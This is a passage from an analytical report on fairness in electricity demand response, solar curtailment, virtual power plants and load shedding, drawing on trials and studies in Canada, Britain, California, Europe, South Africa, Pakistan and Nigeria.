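The Tech and Central households had the same equipment, so the difference between 5 and 26 percent came entirely from whether households had to make the cuts themselves. On event days when they didn't open the app, Central households still cut their use by about 22 percent and the others by about 2. Some Tech and Manual households matched the best Central ones, but those in the top quarter for cuts opened the app on 54 to 60 percent of days, compared with 32 percent for the top quarter of Central households.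 Larger rewards made no detectable difference to any group.

Automation removes much of the disadvantage of being busy, but it also changes who gets paid. A Manual household that made its group's average cut earned nothing, because the smallest reward required a 10 percent cut, while a Central household that made its group's average cut earned a dollar an event, or about three dollars a month, without having to do anything. That isn't much money, but a utility that paid for automated cuts on a large scale would send most of the money to homes with the right equipment.

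In this trial, households earning under 50,000 Canadian dollars cut their electricity use by about 10 percentage points more than those earning over 150,000, after accounting for program and equipment. Bailey and colleagues take this as evidence that time is more valuable to high earners. The result would also fit Fell's account, in which poorer households have to be flexible.

However, the trial admitted only homeowners in or near a major city, excluded condos and apartments, and required an electric water heater, electric baseboard heating or a fast charger for an electric car. It therefore left out the poorest tenants, who might have the least time and the worst-insulated homes.

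Britain's Demand Flexibility Service reached many more people with much less technology. In the winter of 2022 to 2023, the national grid operator paid energy companies to reduce demand during 22 peak events. *The Impact of Demand Response on Energy Consumption and Economic Welfare* (Jacob, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) studied the largest participant, Octopus Energy, which offered 13 sessions to 1.4 million customers and paid them between £2.25 and £4 for each kilowatt-hour saved. Customers had to sign up once, opt in to each session and make the cuts themselves. In a survey of those who had signed up, 70 percent said they turned off lights, 57 percent avoided using televisions and games consoles, and half did their laundry at another time.

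British Octopus customers who opted in to a session used around 40 percent less electricity during it. That is a far larger reduction than the Manual households managed in Canada, but it covers only people who had just agreed to take part in that session. Among everyone Octopus invited, the reduction was about 10 percent. All the researchers have a financial stake in Octopus.

People in less deprived areas were more likely to sign up and to opt in, and they made bigger cuts. Signing up lowered use by 22.7 percent in the least deprived areas and by 17.2 percent in the most deprived. The gap was wider in kilowatt-hours, at 0.106 kWh against 0.064 kWh, because richer areas use more to begin with. At the same payment per kilowatt-hour, the average household in the least deprived areas would earn about 64 percent more. People in deprived areas still made substantial cuts, and the program could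 not raise anyone's bill directly, so this is an unequal gain rather than a loss. When customers heard about a session only on the day, their response fell by about a quarter.

Nesta, a British innovation charity, studied people's experience of the service and found that participants thought single and older people might be better placed to benefit, but didn't generally see this as unfair. Larger households used more electricity and so could save more if they could shift it.

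### Who owns the devices and who can override them

The Canadian utility installed its controllers on appliances that households already had, so a household without a suitable appliance had nothing for it to control. In its *Demand response briefing*, CREDS, a British energy research center, expects low-income households that can't afford a large battery, or have no room for a heat store, either to respond by hand or to join a scheme that provides and controls the technology. Joining a scheme spares them the purchase and the effort but gives someone else some control over their home's temperature. Pooled home batteries raise similar questions.

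In the Central program, people could opt out before an event or take back control of a single device during one. They did so for only 4 percent of the devices involved, and 90 percent of those opt-outs concerned thermostats. This suggests that most of the discomfort comes from turning down the heat, which makes a drafty house cold. A tank of hot water stays warm with its heater off, and a car that charges at midnight instead of six is just as full by morning.

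The low opt-out rate is reassuring if it means most people didn't mind the cuts. But they may have left the setting alone because small tasks on an app don't get done, which is also why Tech households rarely pressed their button. If so, the default that helps a busy household earn money also makes it less likely to object when the heating goes down. A right to override that depends on an app is of little use to someone who is frail or confused, or has no smartphone. The trial tracked electricity use, app use and outdoor weather, but not indoor temperatures, so it can't show whether the people who didn't opt out were comfortable.

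Automation also created a new peak when an event ended, because heaters and chargers came back on together. Bailey and colleagues suggest staggering the start or end of the cuts across homes. That would probably work, but someone would have to decide whose heating comes back last. A program that minimizes only the peak doesn't account for insulation, so it could leave a poorly insulated home waiting longest.

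### Opting in, bill protection and medical exemptions

The simplest safeguard is to make a tariff voluntary, as Maryland's regulator asked for the full-scale version of its tariff. This protects households that can't shift their use, but only if they know to stay on the flat rate, and many don't. CREDS's *Who needs flexibility anyway?* describes a task in which a representative sample of British bill payers had to pick the best time-of-use tariff for a given pattern of consumption. Although they had full information and needed only primary-school arithmetic, just 44 percent chose correctly, and 39 percent of those in lower social grades did.

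Another weakness of voluntary enrollment is that it can raise the flat rate for customers who stay on it. Customers who use little at peak have the most to gain from leaving, and as they go, the average cost of serving the rest goes up. In the example, if only households like the two in the table remained on the flat rate, and none of them shifted their use away from peak, the utility would need 14.3 pence per kilowatt-hour instead of 13.6 to cover its costs. The inflexible household could then pay the £522 even without joining the new tariff.

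California, by contrast, made time-of-use rates the default, with legal protections. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Phase IIB Decision Addressing Residential Default Time-of-Use Rate Design Proposals* (2019) prepared the switch, beginning in October 2020, for customers of Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison. Customers can opt out, but Sintov points out that people tend to stay on whatever rate they are given.

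California's *Public Utilities Code section 745* sets out the safeguards. Customers can opt out without paying a fee, and must get a yearly summary of what every available rate would cost. The rates must not cause unreasonable hardship for older people or economically vulnerable customers in hot regions. Before approving default rates, the commission also had to consider evidence on hardship in hot areas, assuming that people there did not change their peak use. This test is sensible because it includes people who can't change when they use power.

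The law also requires at least a year of bill protection, during which a customer on the default rate can't pay more in total than they would have on the old rate. For the inflexible household in the example, that means paying £496 in the first year and £522 in the second. Bill protection delays the loss and gives the household a chance to see it coming and opt out, but it doesn't help someone who never looks at the comparison.

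The guarantee also gives households less reason to shift their electricity use away from peak hours. That household would have to shift more than half a kilowatt-hour a day, almost a fifth of its peak use, before its bill fell below the protected amount, and smaller shifts would save it nothing. This may be better for health, because a family that understands the guarantee has less reason to sit in the heat to save money.

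California law goes further for people with medical needs. It bars utilities from moving customers on the medical baseline program, the state's discount for households that need extra energy for health reasons, to default time-of-use rates without their consent. This completely removes the tariff's penalty for enrolled households. TURN, a California consumer group, argued that very few eligible households were enrolled and asked the commission to delay default rates until enrollment reached at least 50 percent. The exemption also leaves out many older people who have no qualifying illness but still need to stay cool. In the southwestern pilot, elderly households were one of the two groups whose bills rose most.

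Paying people to cut back, instead of charging them more, avoids these gaps because a household that does nothing keeps its old bill, whether or not it is on a list. *Flex-ability for all*, by the energy policy advisers RAP, recommends making such "upside-only" offers in Europe and giving poorer homes priority for insulation and flexible devices. *Section 745* treats rebates as a separate category, outside its limits on default pricing.

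*Incentive based emergency demand response effectively reduces peak load during heatwave* reports that a rebate program lowered peak use without harming vulnerable groups, and that households with children showed no significant difference in response from those without. But electricity use is an unreliable measure of harm, as the results for Hispanic households in the southwestern pilot showed, and a low-income family may give up cooling for a payment just as it would to avoid a charge. If the utility recovers the rebates through everyone's rates, households that can't respond also help pay those that can, although they may get some of that money back if lower peak use makes power cheaper for everyone.

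## Grid limits on homes with solar panels and batteries

On a sunny afternoon, homes with solar panels often produce more power than they use, and the surplus flows back toward the substation over lines designed to carry power the other way. When the surplus exceeds what a local line can carry, the grid operator has to turn down some homes' panels, which is called curtailment. In the evening, the same line may not have enough capacity for every home to charge a car at once. To study how homes could share this limited capacity, researchers have mainly run conventional optimizers in simulation, without learned models.

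### Why the last home is the cheapest to restrict

A kilowatt from any home counts the same toward the limit that keeps the street's transformer from overheating, but voltage limits depend on where the home is. A home that exports power raises the voltage at its end of the wire, and the rise is larger the farther the power has to travel. Too high a voltage can damage appliances. Heavy consumption lowers the voltage, also most strongly at the far end of the wire.

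Suppose three homes stand at equal distances along one line, and each could export 6 kW. Every kilowatt that crosses a section of wire raises the voltage beyond it by half a volt. The near home's power crosses one section, the middle home's two and the last home's three, so the voltage at the last home, the highest on the line, rises by

> 0.5 × (near home's exports + 2 × middle home's exports + 3 × last home's exports)

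If all three homes export 6 kW, the voltage rises by 18 volts, but the line's limit is 9. Switching off the last home's exports keeps the rise within the limit and cuts total exports by 6 kW, while halving everyone's exports cuts them by 9 kW. A solver that maximizes total exports therefore blocks the last home's exports every sunny afternoon.

| Rule | Near home | Middle home | Last home | Total exports |
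|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 6 kW | 6 kW | 0 kW | 12 kW |
| Proportional fairness | 6 kW | 3 kW | 2 kW | 11 kW |
| Equal exports | 3 kW | 3 kW | 3 kW | 9 kW |

Proportional fairness lets each home use 3 of the 9 volts. This keeps the last home connected and reduces the total only slightly, but that home still gets only a third of what the near home gets because of its location.

Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, found this pattern in a simulation of five homes on a real power line in the Swiss municipality of Walenstadt. The rule that minimized total curtailment curtailed homes very unequally, depending on their electrical distance from the substation. Maximizing the product of the homes' exports, which is equivalent to proportional fairness, also produced rather unequal cuts that depended on distance.

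Four other rules they tested make homes equal in some respect. Matt and colleagues show that all four use one formula, which moves every home the same fraction of the way from a guaranteed minimum to the most it could claim. The rules differ only in how they define the minimum and the claim, but that difference matters a lot to small producers. Suppose one home could export 2 kW and another 8 kW, and together they must give up 4 kW. Equal cuts leave the small producer with nothing and the large one with 6 kW. Equal percentages leave them with 1.2 and 4.8 kW, and a common cap leaves them with 2 and 4 kW. *Fair Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources with Volt-Var Control and PV Curtailment* (2022) also found that equal cuts hurt the smallest exporters most. A household that could afford only a few panels would have good reason to object to equal cuts.

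### What equal limits cost

Many utilities avoid these choices by setting a cautious fixed limit and connecting customers in the order they apply. Once a line is full, the next applicant must pay for an upgrade or go without (Aydin, Holt and Almassalkhi, 2025, *Fairness-aware Dynamic Hosting Capacity and the Impacts of Strategic Solar PV Curtailment*). Early adopters, who are often wealthy, can therefore use up a line's capacity before their neighbors apply (Mohamed Ali, Raeisi and colleagues, 2025, *Large-Scale Processing and Validation of Grid Data*).

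The alternative is a dynamic operating envelope, a limit for each home that changes with conditions on the line. *Risk Assessment of Fair Multi-Period Dynamic Operating Envelopes under Uncertainty* (2026) briefly describes the approach. In Australia, SA Power Networks has run a trial of flexible solar exports, and Energex offers dynamic connections (both cited in *Coordinated Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Network-Admissible Flexibility at the Grid Edge* (2026)).

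Giving every connection the same solar capacity can appear to greatly reduce the total a network can take. *Fairness for distribution network hosting capacity* (Rubbers, Kerckhove and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much solar capacity four real feeders in North West England could take, first when maximizing the total and then when giving every connection the same amount.

| Feeder | Connections | Largest total | Equal shares | Capacity lost |
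|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 658 kW | 520 kW | 21% |
| Medium, many branches | 23 | 699 kW | 442 kW | 37% |
| Large | 175 | 1,575 kW | 937 kW | 41% |
| Medium, mostly one long line | 30 | 922 kW | 325 kW | 65% |

Equal shares reduce total capacity most on the long unbranched line, because its weakest point sets the limit for all 30 connections. Even there, 325 kW split equally gives each connection almost 11 kW, and the equal share on the large feeder is about 5 kW. Both are more than a typical British home system of around 4 kW. The largest totals are partly unrealistic, since they depend on installations no house could hold, including one of 1,000 kW at a single connection on the large feeder. With a realistic cap on each roof, equal shares would probably reduce the total by much less.

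Partial equality also requires a much smaller sacrifice than full equality. For a real Swiss network, Mohamed Ali and colleagues found that halving the variance in solar capacity between locations would reduce owners' profit over 20 years by less than 1 percent. Perfect equality would have reduced total solar capacity from about 840 to 300 kW.

A fairness rule can also waste power because of how it is written. Quessongo, Gebbran and Unsihuay-Vila (2026), in *Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow*, simulated a day on a 33-bus network. Their fair limits raised curtailment from 2.1 to 5.8 MWh, though no producer lost more than 11.3 percent of its available energy. But under their method, a producer's fair limit cannot exceed its limit under the plan that maximized the total. The fairness step can therefore lower limits near the substation but cannot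 raise any at the far end, which comes close to levelling down. By design, the method also leaves part of the line's capacity unused, so not all of the extra 3.7 MWh of curtailment comes from sharing the limits more fairly.

The comparison also depends on what happens without a fair rule. In *Reducing the Unfairness of Coordinated Inverter Dispatch in PV-Rich Distribution Networks*, Lusis, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) found that fair central coordination wasted less solar power than leaving each home's equipment to react to its own voltage.

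### More panels in exchange for a few lost hours

A fixed limit has to be safe in the worst hour of the year, so it leaves capacity unused in most other hours. Aydin and colleagues at the University of Vermont tested whether a utility could allow more panels and curtail their output in the few hours when the line is full. They used a 36-bus network with 14 solar locations and recalculated the limits every five minutes.

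At one sample moment, maximizing total exports allowed 6.08 MW but gave two of the 14 locations nothing. Giving more weight to locations with high demand reduced the total to 5.78 MW and left eight locations with nothing. Proportional fairness with the same weights allowed 5.79 MW, and all 14 locations could export.

The researchers then sized each location's panels to the lowest limit it received during the day, so that no curtailment was necessary, and enlarged all the panels by 50 percent. Their preferred rule still maximized the total but required capacity to follow each location's demand fairly closely. Under this rule, curtailment equaled 6.9 percent of the original output, compared with 10 percent when the total was maximized without that requirement. At a carbon price of $100 a ton and a cost of $0.20 per curtailed kilowatt-hour, the fairer rule turned an annual loss of about $12,000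 into a gain of about $36,000.

Fairness helped here because panels stay in place while the limits change. Maximizing total capacity without a fairness rule concentrates it in a few places and can cut a location's limit to almost nothing at the sunniest hours. Spreading the panels out makes better use of the line. The dollar figures are less convincing than this explanation because they count the social value of avoided carbon as income and leave out the cost of the additional panels.

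### Homes with panels and homes without

All of these rules share capacity among producers, who are not representative of the public. *The energy injustice of household solar energy*, a review of 87 articles, found strong evidence that the households that adopt rooftop solar are mainly affluent. In the United States, *Unequal Uptake* found that low-income households were 25 percent less likely than high-income ones to buy panels through an online marketplace.

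In *Group fairness in power systems computation*, De Winkel, Verdaasdonk and colleagues (2026) asked whether fair algorithms treat homes with and without panels alike. They simulated a 55-node grid, modeled on one in the Dutch village of Heeten, with electricity data from 2019. Whenever the grid would exceed a limit in a 15-minute interval, a solver reduced some homes' solar output or consumption. Every home could always draw at least 1 kW. The researchers set the substation's limit low, at 35 kW, so that the solver would intervene often.

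The study compared three objectives for limiting homes' power. Minimal intervention minimizes the total cut. The proportional rule cuts each home in proportion to what it is producing or using, which is simpler than the logarithmic formula of the same name. The min-max rule first minimizes the largest cut to any one home, then minimizes the total cut.

They tested for demographic parity, a measure from research on algorithmic fairness that requires both groups to have the same chance of a good outcome (a ratio of 1). A home had a good outcome if it avoided the worst quarter for both unserved energy and hours of restriction, or if its compensation was in the top quarter.

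| Scenario | Voltage violations in a year | Overloads | Closest to parity | The other two rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,804 | 168 | Minimal intervention, slightly favoring homes without panels | Favored homes with panels |
| Short lines | 0 | 127 | Minimal intervention, at parity | Slightly favored homes without panels |
| Long lines | 5,552 | 197 | Min-max | Further from parity |
| Baseline, no profit from curtailment | 3,804 | 168 | Minimal intervention, at parity | Slightly favored homes with panels |

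(The printed formula for the ratio puts homes without panels on top, although the text describes values above 1 as favoring homes with panels. The effect of changing the compensation fits the text.)

Panel owners' advantage was mostly financial. A home received €0.30 for each kilowatt-hour it gave up, but a panel owner would have earned only €0.10 by exporting it. Suppose a rule cuts every home on a street equally, by 100 kWh. Each panel owner loses €10 in sales, receives €30 and comes out €20 ahead without noticing any disruption. Each home without panels also receives €30, but has to do without 100 kWh of heating, cooking or charging.

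Ordinary inequality scores did not capture this. Minimal intervention had the worst Gini coefficient for unserved energy, 0.88 compared with 0.72 for min-max, yet it came closest to parity between groups in the baseline. It concentrates cuts on a few homes, which is unequal across individual homes, but those few can include both groups in similar proportions. Researchers studying local grids rarely check for disparities between groups. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, a 2026 review by De Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, excludes measures of parity between groups from its scope.

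However, the definition of a good outcome has a serious weakness. High compensation alone is enough to meet it, so a home that the solver restricts heavily can count as well treated because the operator paid it so much. That might be reasonable for a family that delays charging a car, but not for someone who needs more than 1 kW to keep a sickroom warm. The gaps between the groups also depended on the cutoff, growing when the median replaced the 75th percentile and shrinking when the 90th did. The study had no data on income, so it shows an advantage for panel owners, who are richer on average but not in every case.

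De Winkel and colleagues suggest lowering the payment for curtailed solar power to what the owner would have earned. In their simulation, this did more for parity than either fairness rule. They also propose that operators report every curtailment and the conditions that caused it, because lower payments give operators less reason to avoid curtailing.

### Keeping households in a virtual power plant

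A battery can store the midday surplus, and a company can pool many batteries into a virtual power plant. When the grid needs power, the operator signals the batteries to discharge together, and the households get paid. Tesla, for example, pays $2 to $5 per kilowatt-hour. An operator that maximizes its profit from each discharge calls on the cheapest households first, so the same households supply most of the power and earn most of the money.

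Chen and Xu (2026), in *Fairness as an Investment*, modeled what happens when the operator has to spread its calls. Their rule limits the gap between the most and the least energy taken from any household. At a fairness level of f, between 0 and 1, the gap can be at most (1 − f) times what it would be under the cheapest plan. The operator must collect less energy in total whenever

> energy collected under the cheapest plan > Σᵢ min(Aᵢ, A_min + (1 − f) × gap under the cheapest plan)

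Here Aᵢ is the energy household i has available, and A_min is the smallest such amount in the pool.

Suppose three homes have 2, 8 and 10 kWh available, larger batteries are cheaper to use, and the grid needs 16 kWh. The cheapest plan takes nothing from the smallest battery, 6 kWh from the middle one and 10 kWh from the largest, so the gap between the largest and smallest contributions is 10 kWh. At f = 0.5, the gap can be at most 5 kWh, and the operator can still meet the need by taking 2, 7 and 7 kWh. At f = 0.8, the gap can be at most 2 kWh. Since the smallest battery has only 2 kWh, no home can give more than 4 kWh, and the total falls to 10 kWh. Full equality would reduce the total to 6 kWh, because each home could give only 2 kWh.

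Lost energy only reduces profit, but spreading the calls can raise it later if people who take part become more willing to do so again. Chen and Xu describe this with a score, x, that averages a household's recent participation. The share of its energy that the household will offer next time is

> 1 − e^(−6x)

The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Moving some work from a busy household to an idle one might lower the busy one's score from 0.5 to 0.4 and raise the idle one's from 0.1 to 0.2. The busy household would then offer 91 percent of its energy instead of 95, and the idle one 70 percent instead of 45. The operator pays more today to use a costlier home but has more energy to sell next time. This is profitable only if the next event has a high enough price and needs enough of the extra energy.

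The test covered 257 Norwegian households and 225 events. Moderate fairness raised long-run profit, but pushing fairness further eventually reduced profit, in some cases below that of the cheapest plan. A more flexible version of the model relaxed the limit whenever enforcing it would have reduced the energy collected. This version earned at least as much as the original at every fairness level, with almost the same Gini coefficient. Using the households nearly equally lowered that coefficient from about 0.37 to 0.25.

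The weak point is the evidence that responding to one event makes households respond more to later ones. In the Norwegian data, households that had responded more in the recent past also responded more to the next event, but this could partly reflect which households were keen or well equipped to begin with. The steepness of the curve comes from the roughly 54 households that the model fitted best, and the researchers multiplied market prices by about 40 to match what households would accept. When they cut the participation effect to a tenth of its estimated strength, high levels of fairness lost money even with the flexible rule. The model also leaves out fatigue, which would make people less willing to respond if they were called on often.

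Equal use does not always benefit the household. A rule that spreads calls across homes will draw more often on those that are expensive to use because their owners want to keep the battery full in case the grid fails. For someone with an oxygen concentrator, a minimum reserve that the operator cannot use is worth more than an equal share of the payments. Tesla and Base Power, which leases batteries to homes, emphasize keeping some backup for the household.

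Spreading the calls also doesn't help people who have no battery to pool. Some companies address this when they recruit participants. PG&E requires at least 60 percent of participants in one program to come from disadvantaged or low-income communities, and a company called Every Electric installs batteries at no upfront cost and shares the revenue from them.

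## Rationing by district and by household in countries with chronic shortages

Duke's customers in the Carolinas lost power on a single morning, but some utilities cut power every day for years. Over a year, a gap of six hours a day between two districts adds up to about 2,200 hours. The utilities in South Africa and Pakistan followed fixed rules about which feeders to cut. Researchers have proposed cutting power to individual homes instead, and have tested this in simulation using simple rules and conventional optimizers. None of these cases used a learned model to choose whom to cut.

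### South Africa's two kinds of cuts

Eskom, South Africa's state-owned utility, has cut power for two reasons. It used load shedding when the whole country was short of generation. It announced these cuts in numbered stages, and residents could look up their area's turn in a published timetable. Eskom also carries out what it calls load reduction. Even when the country has plenty of power, it switches off feeders where illegal connections and tampered meters overload the local equipment.

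In South Africa, power cuts aimed at particular areas continued after the national shortage ended. By mid-November 2026, the country had gone 546 days without load shedding, the rotating cuts shared nationwide, and Eskom had about 6,900 MW more capacity than customers needed, according to SAnews' *Eskom makes strides towards ending load reduction* (2026). Yet 102,551 customers were still subject to load reduction, which targets particular areas.

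Load reduction originally affected 23.5 percent of Eskom's 7.2 million customers, according to SAnews' *Over one million customers removed from load reduction as Eskom performance improves* (2026). Eskom's program to end it covers 971 feeders with about 1,700 customers each. By September, only Gauteng and KwaZulu-Natal still had load reduction, according to eNCA's *Load reduction eradication programme yielding success* (2026). Eskom plans to end it there by March 2027.

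Eskom makes these cuts mainly to protect its transformers, since an overloaded transformer can fail and leave everyone it serves without power until a crew replaces it. But a household with a legal connection and no debts still loses power because of what its neighbors do.

The program relies partly on smart meters. *Eskom smart meters target load-reduction hotspots* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Eskom had installed 517,872 on the affected feeders by October, about 90 percent of its target. Intimidation, safety incidents and work stoppages had disrupted more than 122,000 planned installations. Eskom is also enrolling more people in Free Basic Electricity, an allowance for poor households. Only 27 percent of the 2.1 million eligible customers are registered, so some people with illegal connections may be entitled to free power they don't receive.

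### Longer outages for feeders with more theft

In Karachi, the utility K-Electric sorts feeders by their "aggregate technical and commercial losses", the share of electricity it isn't paid for because the wires lose it, people steal it or customers don't pay their bills. Feeders with higher losses get longer daily outages.

*NEPRA orders K-Electric to end load-shedding* (Bhutta, 2026) reports that Pakistan's power regulator, NEPRA, examined 620 of these feeders, which serve nearly 2.37 million customers. Feeders with very high losses, which serve about 1.18 million of those customers, had no power for an average of 12 hours and 14 minutes a day, though K-Electric's own schedule allowed at most ten hours. High-loss feeders averaged 10 hours and 39 minutes, also above a ten-hour limit. The limit for medium-loss feeders was six hours, and 68 percent of them had outages at least that long.

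NEPRA ruled in September 2026 that the practice was unlawful. Utilities may cut power because of technical constraints, emergencies, or shortages of generation or transmission, but not to recover revenue or reduce losses. The regulator called the practice collective punishment, incompatible with K-Electric's duty to serve customers without discrimination. It ordered the company to stop cutting whole feeders on this basis and to disconnect thieves and defaulters individually. It also gave K-Electric 30 days to submit a plan for installing aerial bundled cables, insulated lines that are harder to tap illegally.

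NEPRA had already fined K-Electric 50 million rupees for similar violations, or about 21 rupees for each of the 2.37 million customers. A fine of that size is a weak deterrent if the outages save the company more.

The order did not end the practice quickly. In late October, 28 percent of Karachi's feeders still had outages because of theft and unpaid bills, according to The Express Tribune's *'72% of Karachi feeders free of loadshedding'* (2026). The courts have offered customers little help so far. In one case against K-Electric, a lawyer alleged that the company was refusing to obey judicial and regulatory orders (The Express Tribune's *Court reserves verdict on plea against load-shedding* (2026)). In November, the Sindh High Court dismissed a petition against load shedding over unpaid bills and told the petitioner to go to NEPRA, the regulator, whose orders have been slow to take effect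 (Express News' *سندھ ہائیکورٹ نے نادہندگی کی بنیاد پر لوڈ شیڈنگ کیخلاف درخواست خارج* (2026), in Urdu).

The practice extends well beyond Karachi. Pakistan's power minister, Awais Leghari, told a parliamentary committee in September that about 3,500 of the country's 14,000 feeders had load shedding because of theft and line losses. He also said that distribution companies were shedding several hundred times more load than the rules allowed, according to The Express Tribune's *Power companies faulted for crippling outages* (2026).

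### The case for cutting where revenue is lost

Utilities have a serious argument for these cuts. Suppose a company buys power at 20 rupees per kilowatt-hour and sells it at 30. What it earns on each kilowatt-hour it sends to a feeder is

> price × (1 − loss rate) − cost of power

The power company earns 7 rupees on each kilowatt-hour it supplies to a feeder with 10 percent losses, but loses 5 rupees on each one at 50 percent losses. If the second feeder uses 1,000 MWh a day, the company loses 5 million rupees a day supplying it, and a 12-hour outage could save about half of that. Taxes or higher prices for paying customers have to cover the loss. Otherwise, the company eventually can't pay for power for anyone.

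But this sum counts only the company's money. In the example, a company that maximized its income would cut every feeder with losses above 33 percent, even when it had plenty of power. It would ignore the harm to customers, whereas planners in the three-feeder example at least put a value on lost power.

The cuts are also a poor way to get people to pay their bills. The feeders NEPRA examined have about 3,800 customers on average. If one typical household starts paying, its feeder's loss rate falls by less than 0.03 percentage points, far too little to shorten the outages. A family that has always paid can escape the outages only by moving or buying its own power source. By Broome's theory of fairness, a paying household on a high-loss feeder has as strong a claim to power as one on a low-loss feeder, so half a day without power is unfair to it.

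The economist Fiona Burlig and colleagues found that Indian utilities buy less electricity when wholesale prices rise. Blackouts can therefore result from a utility's decision to buy less power, even when power plants could produce more.

If the wholesale price in the example rises from 20 to 25 rupees while the retail price stays at 30, the threshold above which the company loses money on a feeder falls from 33 percent losses to 17 percent. Feeders with moderate losses also become candidates for cuts. Pakistan has made a similar choice at the national level. Leghari told the committee that the price of a gas cargo had risen from $30 million to more than $95 million, and that load shedding at peak hours had reduced fuel costs.

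Total unserved energy would be the same whether a power plant broke down or the utility decided not to buy power. A fairer rotation would spread the outage hours more evenly in both cases, but only a change in prices, subsidies or the utility's duty to supply would remove the incentive to buy too little.

### Smaller groups of neighbors

Pakistan plans to switch off individual transformers instead of whole feeders. Geo News' *Govt plans transformer-level power control system to curb electricity theft* (2026) puts the number of transformers at about 190,000. Leghari expected the regulatory framework by April or May 2027, but Radio Pakistan's *Transformer-Based Load Management being implemented across KP* (2026) reported in November that work had already begun in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province.

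Cutting power by transformer instead of by feeder spares more paying homes when non-payers live close together. Suppose a feeder serves 3,800 homes through 40 transformers of 95 homes each, and 1,140 homes don't pay. Cutting the whole feeder takes power from 2,660 paying homes. If all the non-payers are on 15 transformers, with 76 on each, the utility can cut only those 15 and affect 285 paying homes. But if non-payers are spread evenly, every transformer has 28 or 29 of them, and the utility must either cut all 40 or choose among them arbitrarily.

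Those 285 households would still have the same complaint. The only way to avoid punishing any neighbor is to control each home separately.

### Simple rules for switching single homes

Researchers in Ghana designed a mobile-phone unit that lets a utility switch an existing meter remotely and would cost less than $10 if mass-produced. *Algorithms for Fair Load Shedding in Developing Countries* (Oluwasuji, Malik and colleagues, 2018) assumed that every home had such a meter and compared four heuristics, quick rules that find a workable plan without searching for the best one.

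Switching off individual homes also wastes less power than switching off whole feeders. If the grid is short by 100 kWh and the smallest group of homes a utility can switch off uses 150 kWh, the utility cuts 50 kWh more than it needs to. By switching off single homes, it can match the shortage closely.

The first heuristic, Grouper, sorts homes at random into groups that each use enough power to cover the shortage, then disconnects the group whose members have the fewest past disconnections in total. The other three rotate outages among homes, so no home loses power again until every other home has had its turn. Consumption-Sorter starts with the homes using the most power, Random-Selector picks homes at random, and Cost-Sorter starts with the homes that seem to need power least at that hour.

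The researchers measured need with a value they called comfort, which is a home's usual consumption at a given hour of the week divided by its consumption in its busiest hour. A home that normally uses 0.4 kWh at 3 a.m. and 2 kWh at its evening peak has a comfort value of 0.2 at night and 1 in the evening. Since each home's peak counts as 1, a home with a fan and a light can matter as much as one with several air conditioners.

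No suitable household data existed for Nigeria, so the researchers used 13 summer weeks of records from 372 homes in Austin, Texas, where summer temperatures resemble Nigeria's. They kept only appliances common in both places: air conditioners, refrigerators, washing machines and lights.

| Heuristic | Total disconnections | Most for one home | Total comfort lost | Most lost by one home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
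| Grouper | 78,159 | 317 | 49,048 | 356 |
| Consumption-Sorter | 74,857 | 202 | 48,830 | 174 |
| Random-Selector | 86,307 | 233 | 53,073 | 192 |
| Cost-Sorter | 95,538 | 257 | 52,803 | 209 |

Under Grouper, one home lost power 180 more times than another. Grouper can put homes that have had many cuts in the same group as homes that have had few, so a low total for the group doesn't protect every member. Under the three turn-based methods, the difference between homes was never more than one cut.

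Cost-Sorter caused the least discomfort per disconnection, 0.55 compared with 0.65 for Consumption-Sorter, which disconnects the biggest users first. But Cost-Sorter caused more discomfort in total, because homes that need little power at a given hour are also using little, so a utility has to disconnect more of them to cover the same shortage. Consumption-Sorter did best on every measure in the table.

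### Adding guarantees with an integer program

Taking turns gives each household the same number of power cuts but doesn't account for when they happen. One family may lose power while everyone is at work and another while cooking dinner. Oluwasuji, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Solving the fair electric load shedding problem in developing countries*, addressed this with an integer program, an optimization problem in which some choices must be whole numbers, here 1 (on) or 0 (off) for each home in each hour.

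Let zᵢₜ be that choice for home i in hour t, δᵢₜ the home's comfort value, cᵢₜ its expected demand and gₜ the available supply. Each day, the solver must

> maximize Σₜ Σᵢ δᵢₜ zᵢₜ
>
> subject to: Σᵢ cᵢₜ zᵢₜ ≤ gₜ in every hour; every home is on for 21 or 22 hours; every home gets at least 78 percent of its daily comfort and 75 percent of its daily demand

The limits on hours come from estimating how many homes the supply can support in each hour of shortage. The researchers set the two percentages by searching for values the solver could satisfy. A second version of the program maximizes energy delivered instead of comfort, with both guarantees at 80 percent.

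The comfort version's objective favors small users. Comfort is roughly a home's consumption divided by its own peak, so a kilowatt-hour counts twice as much in a home that peaks at 1 kW as in one that peaks at 2 kW. Without the guarantees, the solver would tend to keep small users on and cut large ones repeatedly. That would often help poorer homes, but it could hurt a large family sharing one meter.

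The researchers compared both programs with the four heuristics on 367 homes over 2,184 hours. The table gives averages over nine runs, and the worst-off home may differ from column to column.

| Method | Hours on, worst-off home | Gap between most and fewest hours | Comfort received, worst-off home | Demand met, worst-off home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, most comfort | 1,920 | 123 | 81% | 78% |
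| Program, most energy | 1,922 | 71 | 83% | 83% |
| Grouper | 1,609 | 695 | 38% | 35% |
| Consumption-Sorter | 1,764 | 1 | 67% | 66% |
| Random-Selector | 1,753 | 1 | 65% | 68% |
| Cost-Sorter | 1,746 | 1 | 64% | 63% |

The worst-off home under either program had power for at least 155 hours more than the best-off home under any of the three methods with turns. The gap in hours between homes was very small under the methods with turns and larger under both programs, so a utility that judged fairness only by the gap would choose a plan that gave every home fewer hours of power. The programs also delivered slightly more total comfort than any heuristic, so protecting the worst-off homes did not reduce the total in this simulation.

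It is doubtful how far these results apply to a country with severe shortages, because the simulated shortage was mild. The researchers set each day's supply at that day's average demand, so the grid could produce as much energy as the homes wanted over the day but could not meet demand at the busiest hours. A grid can guarantee 21 hours of power a day under those conditions, but not in a place like Karachi, where over a million customers had less than 12 hours.

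The homes also used much more electricity than typical Nigerian ones. Under the comfort program, they received an average of about 3,650 kWh each in 13 weeks, while the average Nigerian household with electricity used 570 kWh in the whole of 2010. Because these homes have so much air conditioning, disconnecting a few can free up enough power for many others. A utility whose customers mostly run lights and fans would have to cut off many more homes to save the same amount.

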